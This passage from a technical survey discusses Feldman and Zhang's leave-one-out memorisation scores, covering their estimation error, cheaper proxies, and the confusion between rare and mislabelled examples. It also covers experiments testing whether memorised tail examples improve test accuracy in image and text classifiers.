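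Larger subsets would reduce this distortion but leave fewer networks trained without each example, and Feldman and Zhang picked 70% as a rough balance. With subsets of 50%, the quantity would be close to the Shapley value, a game theory measure of each member's average contribution to a group.

### How precise the estimates are

Feldman and Zhang prove a bound on the error. Here p is the smaller of the share of examples in a subset and the share left out, so p = 0.3:

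mean squared error ≤ 1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2

For t = 4,000, the first two terms are 1/1,200 and 1/2,800, and the third is negligible. The sum is 0.00119, so the standard deviation, its square root, is about 0.035. For t = 2,000, the standard deviation is about 0.049.

The real errors are smaller than the proof's bound, because the proof uses half of the networks for each of the two probabilities and allows for an unlucky draw in which few subsets contain the example. Feldman and Zhang used all of the networks for both probabilities in their experiments. In the worst case, where both probabilities are 0.5, the usual formula for proportions from 2,800 and 1,200 networks gives a standard deviation of about 0.017. For the articulated bus it would be 0.007.

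These figures cover only the chance error in estimating the 70% version of the score. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reports true leave-one-out scores for 150 random CIFAR-100 images, and the estimates tracked them closely. This is a partial check, and a rough one because it used only one network for each omitted image and one for the full dataset.

Feldman and Zhang also repeated the procedure on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 fresh subsets. The two runs produced almost the same sets of high-score examples, though the overlap fell for thresholds near 1, where few examples remain. Influence estimates were less stable. CIFAR-100 has five million pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class, so a threshold set too low selects many pairs whose influence looks large only by chance. Agreement between the runs dropped clearly at thresholds around 0.1. At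 their chosen threshold of 0.15, the runs selected 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and each set contained about 82% of the other.

Feldman and Zhang found similar results when they compared ResNet50 with ResNet18, Inception and DenseNet, though the estimates differed more between networks whose accuracy differed more. All of these are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, so the comparison provides little evidence about vision transformers.

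### Why retraining the last layer is not enough

Retraining only the last layer of the network is much faster. Feldman and Zhang trained a ResNet50 once on all of CIFAR-100 and recorded the output of its second-to-last layer for each image. For each 70% subset, they then trained only a new final layer on those outputs, which cut the training time by a factor of 720. With this method, only 38 training images had estimated memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099, or 36% of the training set, with full retraining.

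The shortcut fails because the lower layers had already learned from every image and its label. Even if a photograph was left out of the subset, the first training had already placed it close to others of its class. The accuracy figures fit this explanation. The retrained final layers reached 75.8% on test images, about the same as the original network, while networks trained entirely on 70% of the data reached only 72.3%. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorisation takes place in the deep layers. Leaving an example out therefore requires excluding it from all of training.

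### Does the score measure memorisation?

In July 2026, *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* challenged the leave-one-out score with a different measurement. Each training image receives an extra random label, one of 10,000 for CIFAR-100. An added output layer learns to predict these labels from the network's internal features, without affecting the rest of the network. Because the labels are unrelated to the images, the layer can get them right only if the features still contain enough detail to identify individual images.

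The extra layer's accuracy on each CIFAR-100 image, averaged over 50 networks, had a correlation of only 0.08 with Feldman and Zhang's score for that image. Noise doesn't explain the low correlation, because repeated estimates of the new measure correlated at about 0.9. According to the paper, the leave-one-out score "directly measures generalization". It treats each example as a validation set of one and records whether the rest of the data was enough to classify it. Two near-identical images that differ from everything else would both get low scores, even if the network had stored both.

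Networks fit almost every training label, so an example's score usually equals one minus its held-out accuracy. Feldman and Zhang make much the same point. The definition is meant to work this way, because Feldman is asking whether the algorithm needs an example's own label in order to fit it. A network may store many details of an ordinary frog photograph without needing any of them to classify it as a frog, and the theory gives no reason why storing them should improve accuracy. When an extra layer is used to recover random labels from a network, the result also depends on the layer, since one with more computing power recovers far more of the labels from the same network.

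The objection is stronger for small groups. A network may have to learn a subpopulation from its only two examples, yet each has a leave-one-out score near zero because the network can still learn from the other. Subsampling raises the estimates for such pairs to about 0.3, but makes almost no difference for groups of five or ten. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu proved that an accurate model may have to store a lot of information about its training inputs even when almost no subpopulation has just one example. Leave-one-out scores would not reveal this storage. A low score therefore shows that a label was predictable from the other examples, but not how much the network stored.

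### Cheaper substitutes

Thousands of training runs are still too many for most projects. *Anatomy of a failure*, a 2026 study of image networks in scientific fields, estimated scores for only the hardest 5% of training examples and assumed that the rest contributed nothing of interest. Other researchers have looked for proxies that can be computed from one or a few training runs and that rank examples in roughly the same order.

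The consistency score is closely related to the memorisation score and takes no less computation to estimate. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) defined it in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* as an example's held-out accuracy averaged over training sets of different sizes. For MNIST and the two CIFAR datasets, they trained 2,000 networks at each of nine sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data. At any one size, many examples score near 0 or 1, and averaging across sizes spreads the scores out. For some of the lowest-ranked images, held-out accuracy stayed below chance even with 90% of the data. When an image was ambiguous, more training examples of the common pattern made the network more likely to choose the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, four convolutional designs ranked the images similarly, with rank correlations above 0.91.

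Jiang and colleagues then looked for a measure that could replace the 2,000 networks. Distance between images was the most intuitive candidate, but on raw pixels no version of it had a rank correlation above about 0.15 with the consistency score. Learning speed worked much better. The network learns an image that resembles many others of its class early, because the weight changes that fit those images also fit it. The best proxy was the network's confidence in the correct label, averaged over the epochs (passes through the training data) so far. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes a similar quantity, the average loss on an example over all epochs. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* uses the point in training after which the network always classifies the example correctly.

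Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured how sharply the loss curves around each image. They add a small random pattern to the image and measure how much the gradient of the loss changes, then average the squared change over several patterns and all epochs. A large value means the loss curves sharply near that image, as it would if the network had fitted a narrow exception around it. Many of the images with the highest curvature were duplicates with conflicting labels, such as the same face under "girl" and "baby". Such pairs made up 45 of the top 100 on ImageNet. Feldman and Zhang's scores had not identified them, which subsampling may explain. A network gives identical images the same answer, so when it trains on both copies it can get only one right. Each copy would then score around 0.65, well below the most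 memorised images.

In *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (October 2026), Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar proposed a geometric proxy that needs only one trained network. Magnitude potential measures how well a set of points covers a given location. It is close to 1 within the set and falls towards 0 far away, and it gives isolated points more weight than crowded ones. Torkamani and colleagues compute it from the network's raw class scores, once for the image's own class and once for the whole training set, leaving out the image itself both times. The ratio of the first to the second is low when an image lies away from its own class and among images of other classes. The table shows how well the proxies agree with the scores they are meant to replace.

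| Proxy | Source | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| average confidence in the correct label | Jiang and colleagues | consistency score, CIFAR-10 | rank correlation about 0.9 |
| loss curvature | Garg and colleagues | memorisation score, CIFAR-100 | cosine similarity 0.82 |
| loss curvature | Garg and colleagues | memorisation score, ImageNet | cosine similarity 0.72 |
| magnitude potential ratio | Torkamani and colleagues | memorisation score, CIFAR-100 | rank correlation −0.76 |
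| final loss of one network | Torkamani and colleagues | memorisation score, CIFAR-100 | rank correlation 0.51 |

The curvature results are cosine similarities, so they are weaker than correlations of the same size. Cosine similarity, unlike correlation, does not subtract the averages first, so two unrelated lists of positive numbers can still look similar. For example, if two unrelated lists each have a standard deviation equal to their mean, their cosine similarity is about 0.5.

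A good overall ranking can also be poor at the extremes. The best version of the magnitude potential ratio identified 88 (17.6%) of the 500 CIFAR-100 images with the highest memorisation scores, compared with 18 or 19 for simpler measures and 5 expected by chance. Some of the misses are probably due to error in the memorisation scores, since images near the top differ by less than the estimation error. Proxies like these are adequate for sorting a dataset into broad bands, but a study of the most memorised images still needs the full estimator.

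Li and colleagues also list methods that avoid retraining by calculating how the fitted weights would shift if one example were removed. The calculation relies on approximations that become unreliable in deep networks.

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) also applies the leave-one-out idea to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It defines a training image's score by how much less likely the model would be to generate that image if it had been left out of training.

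### Raising a score on purpose

Some proposed data markets would pay sellers according to how much their examples matter to a model, and the memorisation score is one possible basis for the price. In *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025) tested whether a seller could inflate the score. Their most effective method treats an image as a matrix of numbers, calculates its pseudoinverse (a generalisation of the inverse that exists for every matrix), and rescales the result into a valid image with the original label. The seller doesn't need to know anything about the model or the rest of the data.

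On CIFAR-10, with the convolutional network VGG-11, unaltered images had an average score of 0.23. Altering ten of them raised their average by 0.43. On MNIST, where the average was 0.01, the increase was 0.62. The increase shrank as more images were altered, falling to 0.09 on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 altered images. One likely reason is that the altered images then help to predict one another's labels. Do and colleagues used only 100 networks for each set of scores, but these differences are much too large to be noise.

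In these experiments the score worked as defined, because the other data cannot predict a scrambled picture's label. The attack succeeds because the score measures only unpredictability, while a price should reflect usefulness.

### Documents instead of labels

A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it, so a document has no single label to memorise. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) replaced the chance of a correct label with the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly. The score is that share for models trained with the document, minus the share for models trained without it. They used about two million documents from each of three collections: news articles, general web pages and English Wikipedia. For each collection they trained 400 models, each on a random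 quarter of the documents, so about 100 models were trained on any given document and about 300 were not.

Unusual text scored highest, such as passages in capital letters, tables and documents that mix languages. A press notice written entirely in capitals scored 0.65. Reports of particular events scored in the middle, such as a story about a Texas student's suspension at 0.28. Stock-market notices produced from a template scored about 0.04, because hundreds of similar notices remained when one was removed.

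The results differ from those for image classifiers in that the hardest documents had low scores, because even the models trained on them could not predict them well. The models got only 44 to 66% of tokens right on their own training text, so the score is no longer close to one minus the held-out accuracy. A low score can mean either that a document was predictable without training on it or that the model never learned it.

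Training hundreds of copies of the largest language models is not feasible. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that needs only the finished model. They compare the probability of a passage's ending after the passage's own opening with the ending's average probability after random openings from the training data. If "John Doe" is a likely ending after many openings, a model that completes "The murder was committed by" with that name has not necessarily memorised the sentence. On 50 Wikipedia passages, using models small enough to retrain, this measure had a correlation of 0.71 with leave-one-out scores.

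Tiwari and colleagues then applied the test to the largest models they studied in two families, Llama and OPT. By this test, between 55 and 90% of the sequences that an earlier criterion had counted as memorised were just common. Some of the rest may not be memorised either. For example, "Paris" is much more likely after "The capital of France is" than after a random opening, but a model could learn that from thousands of other sentences. Finding out whether it memorised this one would require a model trained without that sentence.

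## What counts as a tail example and what as a typical one

Feldman's theory and the experiments that test it use different definitions of a tail example. In the theory, a training photograph belongs to the tail if its subpopulation is rare among all the pictures the classifier might meet. This depends only on where the data come from, not on the network trained. Experimenters cannot observe this rarity in most datasets, so they use the leave-one-out score, which Feldman introduced as a definition of memorisation. The score depends on the training algorithm and the other training examples. According to the theory, the sole example of a group gets a high score if its label cannot be inferred from the other data, but a high score can also have other causes, such as a wrong label.

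Later work often treats the two definitions as one. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, sort training images by score and then describe those with high scores as members of infrequent subpopulations. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) instead places the essence of long-tailed data in "atypicality rather than mere frequency", and counts an image as long-tailed if its own noise is extreme. Such images are rare, but this definition does not require similar ones to appear later. In Feldman's theory, the whole gain from memorising a label comes from similar images that appear later.

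### Thresholds and the gap between them

Feldman and Zhang set their threshold for significant memorisation at a score of 0.25, though they thought the exact value mattered little. On CIFAR-100, 36% of the training images meet this threshold. On the same dataset, Xu and colleagues classify images with scores above 0.15, about 40% of the training set, as atypical and images with scores below 0.02 as typical.

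Images between 0.02 and 0.15 belong to neither group, so they are also missing from the training sets that Xu and colleagues built from the two groups. Each set contains all the typical images and 0%, 20% or 100% of the atypical ones. Even the largest set is therefore smaller than CIFAR-100.

Test images have no memorisation score because networks never train on them, so Xu and colleagues call a test image atypical if some atypical training image has an influence above 0.15 on it. A test image is typical if no atypical training image has an influence above 0.02 on it and ordinary networks classify it correctly at least 80% of the time. The second condition means that typical test images have high clean accuracy by definition.

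The first check has a similar effect, because 0.02 is close to the chance error of the influence estimates. Suppose the estimates come from 4,000 networks, as Feldman and Zhang's did, and networks classify a certain test image correctly 95% of the time. Each influence estimate for that image then has a standard deviation of about 0.0075. The image's class has about 200 atypical training images. Even if none of them had real influence, there would be about an even chance that at least one estimate exceeded 0.02 by luck. The rule therefore keeps mostly images that networks almost never get wrong.

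### A rare image with one twin

A photograph whose only similar image in the training set is an identical copy has an exact leave-one-out score of about 0. With Feldman and Zhang's 70% subsets it scores about 0.30, because 30% of the networks trained without one copy were also trained without the other. That is above the thresholds of both 0.25 and 0.15, so the photograph counts as memorised. With 80% subsets it would score about 0.20, below Feldman and Zhang's threshold of 0.25. Whether an example counts as memorised therefore depends on the subset size as well as the threshold.

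A score of zero correctly indicates that the network does not need this copy's own label, but it is misleading about whether the photograph comes from a rare group. According to Usynin and colleagues, some researchers prefer exact leave-one-out scores for rare data because duplicates do not raise them.

Feldman's model can be used to calculate how misleading the scores are. In the simplest case, n equally common points each have an expected count of one in a training set of size n, so every training example is a tail example by frequency. If no label is predictable until the network has seen the point itself, points with different numbers of copies have the scores shown in the table. The subsampled score is 0.3 raised to the power of the number of additional copies.

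| Copies in the training set | Share of training examples | Exact score | Score from 70% subsets | Group under Xu and colleagues' thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | about 1 | about 1 | atypical |
| 2 | 37% | 0 | 0.30 | atypical |
| 3 | 18% | 0 | 0.09 | neither |
| 4 | 6% | 0 | 0.03 | neither |
| 5 or more | 2% | 0 | under 0.01 | typical |

The exact score finds only 37% of the tail examples, while subsampling with a threshold of 0.25 finds 74%. Feldman and Zhang adopted subsampling to save computing time, but here it also makes the score a better stand-in for rarity. About a quarter of the examples score between Xu and colleagues' thresholds. Real groups will divide less neatly, with scores more spread out, because the network may learn part of what it needs from a photograph that is only similar.

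### Cases where rarity and score disagree

If a photograph of a very rare species of sparrow is labelled "bird" and the species looks much like common sparrows, networks trained without the photograph will still label it "bird". Its memorisation score will be near zero despite its rarity, because networks don't need to memorise it to label it correctly. Its score could be high in a dataset whose labels are species names, since training on the other sparrows would then lead networks to the wrong label.

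A frog labelled "ship" among a hundred similar frogs belongs to a common subpopulation, and memorising its label gains nothing. Networks trained without the photograph will almost always answer "frog", so its held-out accuracy is close to zero and its memorisation score is close to 1. A correctly labelled singleton with an unpredictable label can score only about 0.9 when there are ten classes, because networks trained without it sometimes predict its label correctly by chance. Mislabelled images therefore tend to rank above rare ones at the very top of a list sorted by score, but they are probably a minority of high-scoring images overall. Feldman and Zhang found that about 32% of ImageNet training images score at least 0.3. Some ImageNet categories have label error rates of up to 4%. Even if 4% of the whole dataset were mislabelled, those images could make up only about an eighth of the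 group scoring at least 0.3.

Feldman's model leaves out ambiguous pictures, such as a blurred photograph that could equally show a cat or a dog. About half of the networks trained without the photograph will pick its label, so its memorisation score is about 0.5 whichever label it has. The score would be much the same whether such photographs were rare or common. Xu and colleagues show a harder case from CIFAR-100, a plate that looks a lot like an apple. It is correctly labelled and unusual among plates, but the images most similar to it are mostly apples. A network trained without it would probably classify it as an apple, just as it would a real apple mislabelled "plate".

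Rare classes are different from rare kinds within a class. Li and colleagues divide the long tail into three levels: class imbalance, unusual but valid examples within a class, and noise. Counting labels reveals rare classes but usually not rare kinds. Class size does not determine an example's memorisation score. Twenty nearly identical photographs of one distinctive monument may all score near zero, because a model trained on any nineteen can classify the twentieth. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images in every class, so it has no rare classes, yet more than a third of its images pass the 0.25 threshold. The ImageNet-LT experiment in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* grouped its results by class size, so it provides evidence about rare classes and only indirect evidence about rare kinds.

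A photograph's score can also change with the size of the training set. Suppose its subpopulation makes up one image in 50,000, and one other image from it is enough to predict the photograph's label. The chance that a training set of 50,000 contains no such image, which is also the expected exact score, is about 37%. It falls to about 14% with 100,000 examples and almost zero with 500,000. The subpopulation's frequency stays the same, but it is no longer low compared with 1/n. More data does not lower the score of the frog labelled "ship" in this way, because training on more frogs only makes the networks more likely to label it a frog.

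*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* compared memorisation scores with known counts, using 100 networks that each trained on a random 80% of 40,000 images. An example's score was the drop in its loss when the network trained on it. Among the long-tail images containing a 9, the ten with the highest scores each appeared exactly once in the full training set, as the theory would suggest. But the scores varied widely, with a mean of 2.41, a standard deviation of 7.54 and a maximum of 80.38, so even among images that were rare by design, some needed memorising far more than others. The individual estimates are rough, since only about 20 networks trained without each image.

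### Separating rare images from wrong labels

*APEX* (2026), a paper on probing networks by perturbing their internal activations, still describes the tail as a mixture of valid but unusual examples and noisy ones. Several methods try to separate the two, but none can check the label of a singleton, because no other training example is evidence for or against it.

The most direct way to tell useful rare examples from mislabelled ones is to check whether an example with a high memorisation score helps the model on other examples. Usynin and colleagues sketch a diagram that places each training example by its memorisation score and its largest influence on any test example. Useful rare examples have high values on both, while mislabelled ones have a high score and little influence. However, the test set may be too small to show that an example is useful. If a subpopulation supplies one image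 in 50,000, a test set of 10,000 images will contain none of its members 82% of the time, and its useful training examples would then look mislabelled.

#### Five measures of how well an example fits

Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, ranked images by five measures of how well the dataset represents them:

- the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer;
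- how much the network's output changes after further training on held-out data;
- how far networks of different sizes agree;
- how confident those networks are on average;
- the strictest privacy guarantee under which a network still classifies the image correctly.

The rankings agreed closely on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also matched human judgement, especially about bad examples. When 50 people saw the same grids of nine images, they agreed on the worst image 80% of the time but on the best only 27%.

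Carlini and colleagues learned most from the images on which the measures disagreed. They merged the first two measures into one ranking of closeness to the boundary between classes, and the next two into one of ensemble behaviour. They call an image a memorised exception if it ranks in the top quarter for ensemble behaviour but in the bottom half for both boundary and privacy. Among Fashion-MNIST shirts, this found pictures that looked like dresses, shorts and T-shirts. They call an image an uncommon submode if it ranks in the bottom quarter for privacy but in the top half on the other measures. On MNIST, this found every 1 written with serifs.

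Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that memorised exceptions still include wrongly labelled, ambiguous and misleading images. The submode rule works for small groups with several members, but it probably misses singletons, because networks trained on different subsets would disagree about them. Neither rule was tested against known wrong labels, and the evidence came from looking at the selected images. Ranking images by the smallest successful perturbation also makes the typical ones more robust by definition, which is a problem for anyone comparing robustness.

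#### Extra views of uncertain images

D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, start from the fact that more data can make a rare example predictable but cannot correct a wrong label. They used augmentation (random flips and crops) as a substitute for more data. They built training sets from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that were 60% typical, 20% atypical and 20% noisy, and shuffled the labels of the noisy images. During training they ranked the images by the network's confidence in each image's given label.

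Without augmentation, the rankings of the atypical and noisy images increasingly overlapped and were indistinguishable by the end of training. With standard augmentation, the atypical images rose in the ranking, while the noisy ones stayed near the bottom until the network began to memorise them late in training. The separation lasted longest when, after three epochs, only the 20% of images the network was least confident about were augmented. This targeted augmentation also gave the best test accuracy on CIFAR-10, but standard augmentation did better on CIFAR-100.

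D'souza and colleagues tried two definitions of atypical, one based on frequency and the other on a consistency score. In the first, atypical images appeared once and typical images twice. The images were chosen at random, so most were probably ordinary pictures with many similar images. In the second, the atypical images were the 20% with the lowest consistency scores, which may already include some of CIFAR's own wrong labels. The results were similar for both, but they are shown as overlapping distributions, and D'souza and colleagues do not report how often the method would sort a single image correctly. Their noise came only from random shuffling, so the experiment did not test ambiguous images.

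#### Forgetting on a second half of the data

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, divide the training set into two halves. They train a network on the first half until it fits every label, then continue training on the second half alone. For each image in the first half, they record when the network learned it for good during the first stage and when, if ever, it forgot it for good during the second.

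When training continues on the other half of the data, the network should quickly forget the label of a frog marked "ship", because that half contains many correctly labelled frogs. It forgets a rare image's label only slowly, as its weights drift, because the other half has no similar images that would change its prediction. It does not forget the label of an image from a complex but well-represented group, because similar images in the other half reinforce that label. Maini and colleagues proved a version of this for linear models whose groups point in unrelated directions. With unlimited further training, the model forgets the rare examples too, so the method depends on stopping at the right time.

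They then gave 10% of the images wrong labels and tested how well each measure found those images. The table shows the AUC, which is the chance that a random mislabelled image ranks as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| when the network learned the image | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| number of epochs with the correct answer | 0.900 | 0.899 |
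| average confidence in the given label | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| when the network forgot the image | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| learning and forgetting times combined | 0.958 | 0.926 |

In Maini and colleagues' figures, the combination of learning and forgetting did best on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Average confidence did slightly better than forgetting time on CIFAR-10, and counting correct epochs did better than forgetting time on CIFAR-100. These results do not support their claim that forgetting time beats the other measures on every dataset.

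Forgetting time is almost no help in finding rare images. The test of this used CIFAR-100's classes merged into 20 broad ones, each made of five kinds with 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. Learning time closely followed the number of images in a kind, but forgetting time hardly did. Even the smallest kind had about 16 images in each half of the data, so the test provides little evidence about singletons.

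Another of their experiments shows that the method can mistake rare images for mislabelled ones. A network trained to distinguish horses from aeroplanes quickly forgot correctly labelled images of aeroplanes on green backgrounds and horses against the sky. The network was relying on the background, and the other half of the data contained many horses on grass, which conflicted with the aeroplanes on green. The plate that looks like an apple would probably be forgotten too. The method also depends on the learning rate in the continued training. The network forgets nothing if the rate is very low and may forget everything if it is very high.

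#### A control for difficulty

Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, compute each example's gradient, the change to the network's last layer that would best reduce the error on that example. They then measure the effective rank, which is how many directions the gradients spread over. The effective rank rises while a network is memorising wrong labels and falls once it has fitted them. They measure an example's contribution to the effective rank by how much it drops when they remove that example's gradient, which does not require retraining.

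They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 images, half of them wrongly labelled. To check whether the measure was simply finding difficult images, they compared three groups at the point where the effective rank peaked. Wrongly labelled images that the network had already memorised contributed 0.075 on average, ordinary correctly labelled images contributed 0.005, and correctly labelled images with the highest loss contributed slightly less than zero. About 96 of the top 100 contributors were wrongly labelled images that the network had memorised.

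The measure is much weaker across the whole dataset. In the main CIFAR-10 runs its AUC was 0.68, and Bathula and Joshi note that plain loss or confidence can do better. Mistakes made by human annotators, which are probably closer to real label errors than random ones, gave a similar result. They made up 94% of the top 100 images but only 40% of all images, and the AUC was 0.61. The measure is therefore useful for finding a short list of wrong labels, but it leaves most wrong labels mixed in with correct ones.

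The control does not show that the measure can distinguish wrongly labelled images from rare ones. Bathula and Joshi used high loss as a stand-in for rare or ambiguous images, which they acknowledge is imperfect. High loss also means that the network has not yet fitted the image, whereas it has fitted the images in the wrongly labelled group. A rare image whose label the network had already memorised would have a low loss and be grouped with the ordinary correct images, where averaging would hide its contribution.

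## Whether memorised tail examples improve accuracy on new data

Researchers can test whether examples with high memorisation scores are useful as a group, even though they can't check the label of a single rare photograph. If Feldman's theorem explains why image networks memorise, removing the high-score images from the training set should lower test accuracy, mostly on test images that resemble the removed ones. Feldman and Zhang found both effects in image classifiers. Results from text, medical images and other training methods are more mixed.

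### Removing high-score images

Feldman and Zhang removed all training images with scores at or above a threshold, trained new networks on the rest and measured test accuracy, repeating this for a range of thresholds. Because networks usually do worse with less data, Feldman and Zhang also trained networks after removing the same number of images at random. On ImageNet, removing the 32% of images with scores of at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 for a random 32%. The high-score images therefore contributed more to accuracy than average ones, even though they include many mislabelled and unrecognisable pictures that probably add nothing.

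Removing the high-score images lowers accuracy by 3.4 points, only 0.8 more than removing the same number at random. Feldman and Zhang suggest that most randomly chosen images are easy and have no marginal value. That helps to explain why random removal lowers accuracy less, but not why it still lowers it by 2.6 points. A random 32% of the images includes about 32% of the high-score ones, so if the others added nothing, random removal would lower accuracy by about a third of 3.4 points, or 1.1. Low-score images evidently matter when many are removed together, just as a network can do without any one of five photographs of articulated buses but not without all five.

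The experiment doesn't isolate memorisation, because removing a photograph takes away its label and anything else a network might learn from it, such as what wheels look like from an odd angle. Feldman's theorem, by contrast, concerns an algorithm that has the example but fails to fit its label.

### Training images that help particular test images

If memorising a photograph helps because more images from its subpopulation appear in the test set, networks trained on that photograph should be much more accurate on some test images than networks trained without it. Feldman and Zhang looked for such cases by selecting every pair of training and test images with the same label in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

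| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in the pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nearly nine in ten of the affected test images depend on a single training image. Feldman's argument relies on this, because an algorithm can't distinguish single examples from outliers. MNIST has few such pairs of training and test images because handwritten digits vary little and each digit has thousands of examples.

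Feldman and Zhang then removed the training images that appeared in the CIFAR-100 pairs, which numbered at most 1,015, or about 2% of the training set. They trained 100 networks with these images and 100 without them.

| | All 10,000 test images | The 888 affected test images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the full set | 76.06% | 72.14% |
| Trained without the influential images | 73.52% | 45.38% |
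| Loss | 2.54 points | 26.76 points |

The affected images make up 8.88% of the test set, so their 26.76-point drop in accuracy accounts for 2.38 points (0.0888 × 26.76), or 94%, of the total drop of 2.54 points. The networks made about 254 more errors, 238 of them on the 888 affected images. On the other 9,112 images, accuracy fell from about 76.4% to about 76.3%. The influential images therefore helped with the test images that resembled them and made almost no difference to the rest. Similarly, in Feldman's model, memorising a singleton's label helps only with its own subpopulation.

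These influential images also improved test accuracy far more than the average training image. Networks trained on a random 70% of CIFAR-100 reached 72.3% accuracy. Removing those 15,000 random images therefore added about one test error for every 40 removed, while removing the influential images added about one for every four.

That comparison somewhat overstates how much the chosen training images help. Feldman and Zhang chose them because they helped with this particular test set, then measured on the same test set how much accuracy fell when they were removed. On a fresh set of 10,000 images, the same training images would be paired with fewer test images, and removing them would reduce accuracy less. But the pairs miss many useful training images, because most subpopulations that make up one image in 50,000 have no member in a test set of 10,000. For every useful training image that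 is in a pair, there could be four or five equally useful ones that are not.

### Near-duplicates and thresholds

In most pairs, a person can see why the training image helps. Feldman and Zhang chose which pairs to display by a fixed rule rather than picking the most striking ones. They also had something like a control, in which they estimated influence by retraining only the last layer. 457 pairs still passed the influence threshold, but most of those showed no visual similarity. This suggests that people do not see a resemblance in just any pair an algorithm selects.

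Influences above 0.4 almost always came from training and test images that were near-duplicates or were photographed together, and CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates. Memorising a photograph helps a great deal if the test set contains almost the same photograph, but that overlap is an accident of how the makers collected the data, so the gain is little evidence of better accuracy on new pictures from elsewhere.

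More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, which limits how much of the result near-duplicates can explain. If this share also holds for CIFAR-100 alone, about 812 of its pairs have influences between 0.15 and 0.4. Those pairs should account for at least 812 × 0.15, or about 122, of the 238 errors on the affected images, so near-duplicates would explain at most about half. This estimate is rough because it adds up influences as if they were independent, and CIFAR-100 may have more near-duplicates than the average across the three datasets.

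The thresholds also affect the counts. A test image with an influence of 0.16 from one training image and 0.14 from another counts as depending on only one. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* calls the score threshold of 0.25 "rather arbitrary", though it found the same general trends at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The 2.54-point loss is less open to this objection than the number of pairs, because Feldman and Zhang measured it on the whole test set with newly trained networks.

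Feldman and Zhang had to train thousands of networks, so they used a low-compute recipe that reached about 73% accuracy on ImageNet, below the best networks of 2020. A more accurate network can predict more labels from the other images, so it may have less to memorise in the same dataset.

### Text and unlabelled images

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal experiment on three text tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions and answers by topic. They started from DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on general text, and trained its top layers on 7,000 to 10,000 examples per task. They estimated memorisation by calculating how much the model's confidence in an example's label would fall if training gave that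 example slightly less weight, rather than by leaving the example out. They checked these estimates on CIFAR-10, where removing the top-ranked images again lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

Annotators had marked the individual phrases in the film reviews as positive or negative, which makes it possible to check whether high-score sentences are unusual. On average, 23% of the phrases in a negative sentence were positive, compared with 36% in the most memorised tenth of negative sentences and 15% in the least memorised tenth. Positive sentences showed the reverse pattern. One highly memorised negative review praises a film's "tremendous promise" before attacking its clichés.

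Removing the most memorised 30% of the SST-2 sentences lowered test accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. On the test set of 1,821 sentences, that means about 26 and 13 fewer correct predictions. Removing examples with high memorisation scores also lowered accuracy more than removing random ones on the other two tasks. This agrees with the ImageNet result that high-score examples contribute more to accuracy than average. However, Zheng and Jiang did not look for pairs of similar training and test sentences, so their experiment does not show whether the benefit comes from rare subpopulations that reappear in the test data.

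Bolatov and colleagues used the same scores on SST-2 to test whether memorised sentences matter more to a model that can memorise them. They compared a DistilBERT with all its layers trained to one with only the last layer trained, which amounts to a linear classifier and can't fit many exceptions. The linear classifier always made more errors. As they removed more of the most memorised sentences, the gap narrowed slightly and eventually became too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the deep model's advantage may therefore have come from memorising rare sentences. But the gap could also narrow because losing any data hurts a flexible model more, and they do not describe a comparison with random removal.

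They also ran a synthetic version of the test, in which they cut the rare cluster in their Gaussian model to as little as one in 2,000 of the negative training examples, or two or three examples in a training set of 10,000, but left the test data unchanged. The mixture classifier kept its advantage over the linear one. This is weak evidence about memorisation, because the mixture classifier has the rare cluster's position relative to the common ones built in, so it can find the rare cluster by estimating where the common ones are.

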